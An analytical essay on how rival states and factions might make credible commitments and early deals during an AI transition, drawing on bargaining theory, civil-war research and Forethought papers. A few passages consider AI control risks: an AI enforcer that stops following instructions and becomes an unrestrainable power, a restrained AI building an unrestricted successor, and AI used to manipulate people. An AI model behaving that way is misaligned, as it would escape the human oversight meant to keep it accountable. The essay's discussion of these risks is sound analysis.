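A deposit could consist of AI chips, many of which the United States would keep in another country and use remotely. The host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. This arrangement avoids setting a date for returning the deposit, after which nothing would back the promise. The deposit could also grow with the economy. However, a country with a decisive advantage might take the chips back by force, so the host would have to be able to destroy them quickly.

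Inside one country, a movement could hand its endowment to trustees, who would give the money to its opponents' causes if the movement broke an agreement. This could work as long as courts protected the trustees. If the movement won control of the government, it could change the law and take the endowment back, so its opponents might insist on keeping the money abroad.

### Removing the option to attack

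A "foreclosure guarantee," as Patell and Guest call it, would make an attack very difficult or impossible, so a later change of leaders would matter much less. For example, a country could build AI systems that lack the abilities an attack requires or refuse to use them. It could also build weapons that fire only in response to aggression.

All of these ideas face serious technical problems. Developers can't yet make AI systems refuse certain requests every time. An adversary would have to inspect the systems it knew about and make sure there were no secret ones. Ordinary research could still lead to a new weapon. A restrained AI system might help build a successor without the same limits, and training every generation to keep those limits could make mistakes very hard to correct.

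The owner of a weapon that responds only to aggression might trick it into detecting an attack that never happened. A weapon with a narrower limit, such as a missile that disables itself over a rival's territory, would probably be harder to fool.

Patell and Guest think it would be very hard to reassure a rival that was certain the United States would gain a decisive advantage and want to use it. They are more hopeful about a rival that has doubts. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50% chance that such an advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would gain it if so, and a 50% chance that the United States would then use it to destroy the rival. The rival's overall risk of being destroyed this way is 12.5%. If it would attack only when the risk was above 10%, a promise that lowered the third chance to 40% would be enough to prevent the attack. The promise also wouldn't have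 to last forever if the rival expected to catch up.

Under these conditions, a combination of modest measures might work. The United States could appoint leaders with a record of restraint, write respect for sovereignty into the rules its AI models follow, and give Congress more say over the use of force. The wording of any law that did this would matter. A bill introduced in 2014 would have required the president to consult Congress about combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. It might not have covered an automated first strike, which could involve no soldiers and be over within hours.

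Similar measures could reassure factions at home. A company could publish a rule that its models must not help anyone, including its own executives, silence political opponents. Outsiders would need to check the models the company uses internally as well as the ones it sells.

### Limiting one's own growth

A rising side could reduce the need for trust by agreeing to gain less power. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, noted that most models of the commitment problem let states bargain over territory or wealth, but not over power. He let them bargain over power in a model where each side's share of military resources determines its chance of winning. War never happened in this model, however large or fast the expected shift, because the rising state could give up enough resources to satisfy the declining one.

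In the earlier example, B's chance of winning rises from 30% to 80% in one year, and no deal is possible with a discount factor of 0.95 and a *d* of 0.2. By Powell's condition, B could keep the peace by limiting its chance of winning to about 58%. It would still get about 44% of the total value, compared with the 24% it could expect if A attacked at once.

States have made such bargains. After the First World War, Britain had the largest navy, but the United States was building a fleet that would soon overtake it. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the fleets of five powers, and the signatories destroyed ships they already had and some they were still building. Battleships take years to build, so each country could expect some warning if another changed its mind. But Japan later gave notice that it was leaving, and the limits ended in 1936.

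Chadefaux also notes that this solution can fail when power comes in large steps, as with a country's first nuclear weapon. A concession may then be too small to reassure the declining side, or so large that it makes the rising side vulnerable instead.

Giving up power can also mean giving up wealth or land that the rising side values for its own sake. If that side cares less about the future than its rival does, it may refuse to give up enough today. Fearon found that a series of small concessions can prevent war, but he assumed that both sides valued the future equally. Chadefaux shows that war can occur when they don't.

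A state that disarms to reassure one neighbor becomes weaker against the others, and its leaders may face resistance at home. In 1930, a gunman shot Japan's prime minister, Osachi Hamaguchi, after his government agreed to further naval limits that many in the army and on the right saw as treason.

AI has some of the features that make this kind of bargain possible. Computing power is easy to divide, and a country that destroyed chips would need time to replace them. But the country couldn't give up what its researchers had learned, and a single new method might produce a sudden jump in power. A company that slowed down to reassure its opponents at home would also lose ground to its competitors.

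A moral movement can make fewer believable promises of restraint. It could accept limits on its campaign spending or on the number of AI systems that may vote, but it can't credibly promise to stop winning converts.

### Growing at the same rate under inspection

Two powers could instead agree to grow at the same rate, with each ready to retaliate if the other pulled ahead. According to Forethought, this requires that each side can observe the other's strength, that no single breach is decisive, and that both care enough about future cooperation. The American and Soviet governments used satellites and inspections to check compliance with nuclear treaties. Their Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defenses so that both countries would remain vulnerable. Each AI power might likewise leave the other a way to disable its systems.

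The main danger is a secret project. Suppose each side has a share of 50 units, and a secret attempt to break away would leave it with 80 if it succeeded and 20 if the other side caught it in time. A side that values every unit equally should keep the deal only if its chance of success is below 50%. A side that values every tenfold increase equally should keep it as long as the chance is below about 66%. Caring more about the future doesn't remove the temptation, because success would bring a permanent gain.

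Forethought also considers agreements that cover only the next 20 years or so, with a commitment to renegotiate. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, which may have made it easier for countries to sign while they were unsure what Antarctica was worth. But a side that had grown stronger by the renewal date could demand better terms, so both sides would have reason to race for power as that date approached.

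Within one country, rival companies could accept equal limits on the computing power they use to train AI, and a regulator could inspect their data centers. Moral factions are harder to keep in balance because nobody can inspect people's future opinions. The factions could instead agree to fixed shares of public offices or money. If one faction later gains far more supporters, this split may seem increasingly unfair, and those supporters will have the votes to end it.

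### Merging what each side needs

If each side depends on the other, both have more to lose from a breach. In 1951, France, West Germany and four other countries put their coal and steel industries under a common authority that could inspect them and impose fines. The authority had no troops, but Chadefaux points out that its inspections would give early warning of rearmament and its precise rules would make any lasting violation look deliberate. Unlike the Versailles treaty after the First World War, the arrangement let Germany's economy grow.

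Forethought suggests that great powers could gradually combine more of their functions, as members of the European Union did with trade policy and, in many cases, their currency. It also mentions a proposal by Goldstein and Salib for rival powers to develop the most advanced AI together. Neither could then use a lead in that technology against the other, provided neither secretly had a better system.

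This protection lasts only while leaving is difficult. Britain left the European Union in 2020, and the other members had no power to stop it. A country that could copy a joint AI system and run it alone would have less reason to stay. Each partner might therefore keep control of something the system needs, such as half of the chips, though a rising partner could eventually build replacements.

Factions in one country already share an army and a tax system, and they could also govern an AI developer together. If several factions had seats on its board, each could see how the models were changing and object. But a faction that later gained a majority on the board would control everything the others had helped to build.

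### Enforcers that the parties build themselves

AI might let great powers build the enforcer they lack. Forethought suggests that each side could let AI systems retaliate automatically if the other broke the deal. It compares this to the Soviet Union's "Dead Hand" system for nuclear retaliation, except that AI could adjust its response to the size of the breach. Each side could also install a system that would damage its own assets if it broke its word. The other side would have to verify that the system would act against its owner.

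The two sides could also create a separate military force strong enough to punish either of them, run by AI systems they had designed together. In the past, such a force would have been an enormous prize for whoever captured it. Forethought hopes that joint design could make AI enforcers tamper-proof and their motives easy to verify.

Using an AI to enforce a promise of restraint would require much more reliable control over AI than developers have now. The enforcer would have to remain stronger than the powers it policed, so it would need upgrades as they grew, and somebody would have to approve those upgrades. If it stopped following its instructions, it would become a rising faction that nobody could restrain.

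Forethought is unsure whether any of these mechanisms would work but is more hopeful than not. It expects them to be relatively untested early on, when both sides may gain most from a deal. The people in charge might also find them too strange to trust.

Within a country, factions could more easily start with an AI arbitrator that decides whether one of them has broken an agreement. They could test it on small disputes and agree in advance on which model to use and what questions to ask it. But its decisions would have little effect without police or officials to enforce them.

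### Outside guarantees in civil wars

Nobody has built an enforcer of this kind, but foreign powers have guaranteed peace agreements inside other countries. In *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, Walter (1997) studied 41 civil wars between 1940 and 1990 and counted a settlement as successful if it ended the war for at least five years.

| Conditions | Civil wars | Successful settlements |
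|---|---|---|
| Outside guarantee | 6 | 6 |
| Serious talks but no outside guarantee | 11 | 2 |
| No serious talks and no outside guarantee | 24 | 0 |

Walter argues that civil wars are hard to settle because the two sides usually have to merge their armies. Countries that make peace with each other can keep their armies, but once a rebel group disarms, it can neither defend itself nor enforce the other terms of the settlement. In the talks to end white rule in Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, the rebel leader Robert Mugabe said he would rather let his opponents hold every seat in parliament than let them control the army.

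The two settlements without a guarantee, in Colombia in 1958 and Yemen in 1970, fit this explanation. Neither country's main factions had organized armies of their own to disband. Colombia's two parties also agreed to divide political positions equally and take turns holding the presidency.

Guarantors might have chosen wars that were about to end anyway, so Walter looked at agreements that failed after the parties had settled the main political questions. In Uganda in 1985, the parties asked four countries for peacekeepers, but Britain and Canada declined and the agreement was never put into effect. In Chad in 1979, a promised African force didn't arrive on schedule, and the new government collapsed within months. These cases support her explanation, but Britain and Canada may have stayed away because they expected the agreement to fail.

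*Committing to Peace* (Walter, 2002) found that 62% of negotiations between 1940 and 1992 led to a signed agreement, but the parties never carried out almost half of these agreements. The book's claim about guarantees is slightly weaker than the one in Walter's earlier article, which said that only peacekeepers backed by a promise of force seemed to help. The book also credits outsiders who verify that both sides are complying.

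*Liberal Social Reconstruction and the Resolution of Civil Wars in Central America* questions whether forceful guarantees are necessary. El Salvador's 1992 peace agreement gives some reason for doubt, since it held although the United Nations sent observers and police instead of a fighting force. Troops also may not be enough. The United Nations sent about 2,500 to Rwanda to support the 1993 peace agreement, but they had little authority to fight, and the agreement collapsed in genocide the next year. That failure is consistent with Walter's view that a guarantor must have its own interest in keeping the peace and be willing and able to punish either side.

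A five-year test is also weak evidence of whether a guarantee would last through a long decline in power. Sudan's 1972 settlement counts as a success, but Emperor Haile Selassie of Ethiopia, who had guaranteed it, lost power in 1974. In 1983 Sudan's president abolished the south's regional government, and civil war returned. Zimbabwe's 1979 settlement reserved 20% of lower-house seats for the white minority, but the government abolished those seats in 1987. The guarantees helped both countries through a dangerous transition but did not permanently protect the weaker side.

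Walter found that the parties needed less outside force when the agreement let each keep some power. In Sudan, northerners and southerners had equal numbers in the army's southern command, and a promise from Haile Selassie was enough of an outside guarantee. Lebanon's 1958 agreement had few political protections, and the United States backed it with 14,000 troops. A weaker side that keeps some armed strength has a better fallback if the agreement fails, so it doesn't need to trust the other side as much.

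No outside country is strong enough to guarantee a deal between the United States and China. Foreign powers might guarantee one between factions in a smaller country, but their power would have to keep up with that of whichever faction gained most from AI.

### Courts that a faction can capture

Factions in a stable country can go to court, so they usually don't need a foreign guarantor. But courts may not enforce the agreements that matter most. Forethought notes that people in most common law countries generally can't sign away income from a contract that doesn't exist yet. Two factions could put their present wealth in escrow, but this would do little if AI later created far greater wealth and the government distributed it equally. Most democracies also forbid vote selling, although voters in the United States can effectively agree to swap votes.

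Even where the law is clear, a rising faction may gain the power to appoint judges and rewrite it. Creating a special court for the agreement might not help. Walter observes that after a civil war, former partisans often staff the new institutions, so neither side can count on those institutions for protection. An established court with judges appointed in different political periods would probably be more reassuring, though a faction that stays in power long enough can replace them all.

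A declining faction could ask for several safeguards, such as a court, a second legislative chamber and regional governments, each able to block a breach. If a rival had a 30% chance of capturing each one, independently of the others, it would have less than a 3% chance of capturing all three. But if winning a single election would give the rival all three, and it had a 30% chance of winning, the chance would still be 30%. Choosing the members of these bodies at different times and in different ways would therefore protect the agreement better than adding another body that the same voters elect on the same day.

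Courts also rely on officials and police to carry out their rulings. If AI systems take over that work, a faction that controls the systems could ignore a ruling without capturing the court. The agreement would then have to specify who can give those systems orders, and what the systems should do when a government tells them to disobey a judge.

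## Should a declining faction seek an early settlement, and should others want one?

Factions that could make binding agreements would still have to choose when to make them. They could learn more about the world and their own values by waiting. But they might also learn which faction was going to win, and that faction would then have little reason to share.

### What both sides lose by waiting

Forethought's 2026 paper on early agreements works out what two great powers, such as the United States and China, lose by waiting. It uses the contest described earlier, in which the winner gets 10,000 units of resources and the loser gets 1, and assumes that both powers value each tenfold increase equally. At even odds, the contest is worth as much to each power as a guaranteed 100 units, because 100 is halfway between 1 and 10,000 on a logarithmic scale. Each would therefore prefer a deal that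 gives it slightly more than 100 units. The remaining 9,800 units are a joint gain, which they can divide however they like.

A power with a chance *p* of winning values the race at 10<sup>4*p*</sup> units, so the joint gain is

10,000 − 10<sup>4*p*</sup> − 10<sup>4(1−*p*)</sup>.

| Leading side's chance of winning | Least the leader will accept | Least its rival will accept | Joint gain from a deal |
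|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

Some deal remains possible until the result is certain, but the leading faction will accept an even split only while its chance of winning is below about 92%.

Forethought shows that waiting shrinks the gain on average, even though news could also move the odds back toward even. Both sides' best estimate of tomorrow's odds must equal today's, since they would already have adjusted for any change they expected. But a move away from even odds reduces the gain by more than an equal move toward even odds increases it. Suppose one side has an 80% chance, which makes the gain about 8,410, and news will soon change that chance to either 65% or 95%, with equal likelihood. The gain would become about 9,580 or 3,690, an average of about 6,630.

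The leader may still want to wait. If the two sides always split the gain equally, a deal today would give the leader about 5,790 units and its rival 4,210. Waiting for the news is worth about as much as a guaranteed 6,500 units to the leader and 2,980 to its rival. The rival therefore wants to settle, but the leader has a reason to wait unless the rival offers more. A deal today that gave the leader 6,700 units and its rival 3,300, for example, would be better for both than waiting.

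All of this gain is insurance, so its size depends on how much the two sides dislike risk. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) argues that the United States should much prefer a guaranteed four-fifths of the wealth from superintelligence to an 80% chance of taking everything. That is true for the powers in this model, which would value the gamble at only about 1,585 units. A faction that values every unit equally would be almost indifferent between the two. Two such factions could still avoid the losses from a fight by settling, but that benefit doesn't shrink as the odds change, so they have less reason to settle early.

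### When one side knows it will decline

In Forethought's model, *p* is a faction's chance of coming out on top in the end. It already includes every change that the sides can foresee, so only unexpected news can move it. Fearon's model instead uses the chance of winning a fight at a particular time, and both sides know how that chance will change. A faction might have a 60% chance of winning if it fought today but only a 20% chance of coming out on top if it waited.

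There is a danger that a declining faction will take preventive action against its rival while it still can. Such situations may be common. Fearon cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who claimed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. The threat of preventive action also gives a declining faction some bargaining power. Even a rival that is sure to be stronger later has a reason to settle early, because a deal might prevent an attack.

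Both kinds of deal fail if the eventual winner won't keep its word, but they require different amounts of trust. Suppose a faction would keep its own promise to split the resources evenly but isn't sure that its rival would. The table sets the previous section's figures for a faction that is certain to lose beside a similar calculation for even odds. (Neither comes from Forethought's paper.)

| The faction's situation | Trust needed if each tenfold increase matters equally | Trust needed if each unit matters equally |
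|---|---|---|
| Even odds of winning, and the alternative is to race | 8% | Even complete trust is not enough |
| Certain to lose if it waits, but able to keep 100 units by acting now | 54% | 2% |

A faction that dislikes risk needs little trust in its rival to settle when the odds are even, because it wants to avoid the race. If it knows that it will decline, it needs much more trust, because it depends entirely on its rival's promise. A faction that values every unit equally gains nothing from insurance but would readily risk 100 units for a small chance of 5,000.

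A winner that values each doubling equally has only a weak reason to break the deal. Going from 5,000 units to 10,000 is worth no more to it than going from 5 to 10, so even a modest penalty might be enough to deter it. But its later leaders might want every unit they could get.

### What outsiders stand to gain or lose

People outside the two leading factions may also prefer a divided future to one that a single winner controls. Forethought points out that one autocrat could impose narrow values on everyone, leaving them nowhere to escape to. With even two separate systems, people could compare them, and the systems could trade with each other. People who are unsure which moral view is right have a reason to want several views to survive. Early terms may also be fairer, because parties that don't know who will be stronger have more reason to choose terms that treat both sides well.

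A commenter on the forum post *How to make the future better* worries that philosophical progress might go off course more easily in a decentralized, competitive world. That is a good reason to care whether a settlement would end the competition. If two powers divided resources but continued an arms race, they might have little time for philosophy.

Early deals can also harm outsiders. *Carving up the future* compares such deals to the Treaty of Tordesillas. Columbus returned from the Americas in March 1493, and within 15 months Spain and Portugal agreed to divide the non-Christian world between them. They had no maps of the new lands, and Europeans hadn't yet agreed that Columbus had found a new continent. During a rapid AI transition, negotiators might reach a deal in 15 days.

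The people who already lived in the Americas had no say in the treaty. Forethought's basic case for early deals is that every party benefits and nobody else is hurt, but a deal between the strongest factions can easily hurt those left out of it, who could include smaller countries, animals and any AI systems with interests of their own.

Moral views that few people hold today would also have little weight in an early settlement. In its earlier work on compromise, Forethought warns that a majority could ban things it doesn't especially value but a minority values highly. Even if a view would win many converts after twenty years of debate, the few people who hold it now can't use that future support to bargain.

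### Signing too soon

The parties may not understand what they are giving up. Forethought distinguishes regret over losing a reasonable bet from regret over a bet that someone later realizes was foolish from the start. For example, a person might sell a claim to future resources because they can't imagine how they would use so much, and later think of many uses they care about.

In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the nation's wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about stock markets, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums. A small number of insiders ended up with much of the wealth. If people made a similar mistake after AI had replaced human labor, they could not easily earn back what they lost.

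A declining faction is especially likely to sign too soon, because its terms get worse as it waits. Whether others should want an early deal depends partly on why the faction is declining. If its rival is building more data centers, an early deal can protect it from force. If the faction expects people to reject its arguments after examining them carefully, the deal may protect an error, and everyone else has a reason to refuse. These causes can be hard to separate, since a rival with better AI might also be better at manipulating people. The faction could reasonably ask for protection against manipulation while still leaving its views open to argument.

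### Why an early mistake might last

People have often been able to undo their predecessors' mistakes because institutions didn't last. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AI could remove the main causes of this instability.

| Why governments have changed in the past | Why this might stop |
|---|---|
| Foreign powers defeated them, as when Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell after 12 years | A world government would have no foreign enemies |
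| Leaders died and their successors wanted different things | AI systems don't age, and their owners can keep copies in many places |
| Soldiers and officials joined a revolt or let it succeed | Loyal AI systems could do their work |
| New technology favored new values, as printing helped to spread Protestantism | One group might be so dominant that no invention would let a rival overtake it |

Aging may matter less than some of the other causes. Finnveden and his colleagues mention an analysis by Anders Sandberg that found the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged.

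They also describe how an institution could keep its aims from drifting by storing an AI system that understood the original aims in detail. When a new dilemma arose, the institution would start several fresh copies of that system, present the evidence to each in a different order, and follow the majority. If each copy independently had a 1% chance of a random error, a majority of five would be wrong only about once in 100,000 cases. But the copies would share any mistake in the original aims, so voting would not correct it. An institution that was very afraid of drift could even stop people from investigating philosophical ideas that might change its aims.

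Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that such an institution could last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to create it. They do not claim that this is likely, and they are not certain an institution could eliminate every source of drift.

A deal between two powers that kept separate armies would be easier to undo. Even a constitutional ban on alcohol lasted only 13 years, partly because it needed ordinary people's cooperation. The three also point out that AI systems that could enforce a compromise without such cooperation would help solve the commitment problem. But the better such systems worked, the harder it would be to correct a bad compromise.

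They suggest two ways to reduce this danger. An institution could resist force but remain open to change through democratic votes or moral reflection. Its founders could also make it more stable in stages, first for a few decades and then for centuries, as they became more confident about what they wanted.

### How long should an agreement last?

An end date limits the harm from a bad agreement. Forethought recommends that major new laws and institutions expire unless people renew them, especially when they concern the rights of AI systems or the use of space. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution and law should expire after 19 years. If AI greatly sped up events, the parties could have the agreement expire after a set amount of computation instead of a set number of years.

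Temporary terms have helped countries cooperate before. The satellite network Intelsat began under interim agreements, which made other countries more willing to join the United States in it. Negotiations on permanent terms began five years later, and the terms took effect four years after that. The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 also had a limited term, and its members later revised their quotas several times.

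States often limit how long their agreements last. Koremenos's *The Continent of International Law* examined a random sample of international agreements and found that most had end dates, including over 80% of economic agreements and just over half of environmental ones. Her 2005 article, *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, found that states use end dates more when they face more uncertainty and are more risk-averse. Both conditions would probably apply during the AI transition.

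But an end date can defeat the purpose of the agreement for a declining faction. Suppose two powers split 10,000 units evenly for 20 years, and by the end one has a 90% chance of winning a renewed race. If that power could dictate the new terms, it would have to offer its rival only about 2.5 units. With so much at stake in the renewal, the race before the deadline could make the agreement collapse early.

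They could weaken this incentive by agreeing in advance to divide any future joint gain equally. A power that raised its chance of winning from 50% to 60% would then raise its share from 5,000 units to only about 5,110. But at 90% it would get nearly 7,000, and it might be strong enough to ignore the rule and take more.

A permanent agreement avoids the race before renewal, but it locks in the judgment of people who knew much less than their successors will. It may also take longer to negotiate than a declining faction can wait. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) found that agreements without an end date took twice as long to negotiate as short-term agreements and those with an end date. Some of the difference could arise because states avoid end dates on subjects that are hard to negotiate anyway. But parties also have more reason to hold out for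 good terms when those terms will bind them for longer.

Rising and declining factions will often want agreements of different lengths. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* (2010) argues that a state expecting to grow stronger gives up future opportunities when it signs an agreement that is hard to leave. Such a state will often ask for a larger share in return, or for an end date or an easy way to withdraw. A declining faction might be better off accepting a smaller share for longer, because a generous agreement that its rival can easily leave offers little protection.

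### Should reflection come first?

The philosopher William MacAskill said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that people are very far from the moral truth and should not lock in today's Western values. People could look back on an atrocity and call it moral progress, so satisfaction with our own values is weak evidence that they are right. He thinks we should spend a lot of time working out what is right, so that the future isn't determined by whichever values happen to win.

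A reply to *Carving up the future* argues that people will lose most of the future's potential value unless they reflect fairly thoroughly before making lasting decisions. It adds that humanity probably won't be patient enough to do so.

Supporters of early deals can answer that people need some security to reflect. A faction that stops to think while its rival gains power may have no resources left by the time it reaches a conclusion. So even people who are very unsure what they want may want stable conditions in which to find out, as Finnveden and his colleagues observe.

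Some factions might not need to agree on details beforehand. A commenter on *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a forum summary of Forethought's paper, suggests that some agents could reflect first and then compensate whoever had been unlucky, as if everyone had bought insurance. Early deals would still be useful, but they should give way to this better reasoning if it worked. However, the winner would have to compensate the others after it knew that it had won, so a declining faction would be unwise to rely on this.

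Factions can also make a deal now that depends on what reflection later finds. In one of Forethought's examples, Ava thinks there is a 10% chance that a view such as total utilitarianism is correct. If it is, she thinks each unit of resources will do 100 times as much good. Ben has no strong moral view. Without a deal, each will have 50 units. Ben agrees to give Ava all his units if the view proves correct, and Ava agrees to give him 6 of hers if it doesn't. Ben's expected resources rise from 50 to 50.4, while the good Ava can expect to do rises from 545 to about 1,040.

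The factions would have to agree on a judge, perhaps an AI system that had passed tests of fairness and rigor. A faction confident in its arguments should find such a deal attractive. One that refused might distrust the judge, or it might expect to lose the argument.

### Settling shares but not uses

Forethought suggests that early deals could settle who will own future resources without settling how the owners will use them. Two powers could agree to take half each and then reflect for as long as they liked. A view with few supporters today could still spread if those supporters persuaded the owners.

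An early division of resources works only if the owners remain free to change their minds about how to use them. If a religious movement put its share into a trust that could only ever serve its present creed, it would fix the use of those resources as well as their ownership. A faction that is declining because its members are leaving might want this, and others would have good reason to object.

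A deal about ownership alone also does little to reassure a faction that expects its rival to do something terrible with its share. The factions could add a short list of things nobody may do. *Carving up the future* proposes that people start looking for such common ground now, and suggests ruling out immortal sadistic dictators and minds designed to lie about whether they are suffering. A broader list would lock in more of today's moral opinion. Factions that disagreed about whether animals or digital minds matter could find the list as hard to negotiate as the rest of the settlement.

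Forethought would also let a court or a later AI system cancel a deal that was clearly unwise when the parties made it. This could free people from a terrible bargain, but it could also give a winner an excuse to argue that nobody sensible would have promised away half the future. The winner might also have a lot of influence over the judge.

People would have less to regret if they committed less. Forethought suggests that society might let each person stake at most, say, 10% of their claim to future resources. A similar limit could work between the two powers in its model, which could guarantee the loser a modest amount and let the winner have the rest. At even odds, this arrangement gives the following values.

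| Units guaranteed to the loser | Units left for the winner | What the arrangement is worth to each side, in guaranteed units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no deal) | 10,000 | 100 |
| 100 | 9,900 | about 995 |
| 1,000 | 9,000 | 3,000 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

Guaranteeing the loser 10% of the resources makes a deal worth 30 times as much to each side as no deal. On the logarithmic scale, this provides 87% of the benefit of an even split. The guarantee doesn't help factions that value every unit equally, and the loser would still have to trust the winner. But the winner would have less to gain from breaking its promise, and would find it harder to persuade a judge that the promise had been a mistake.
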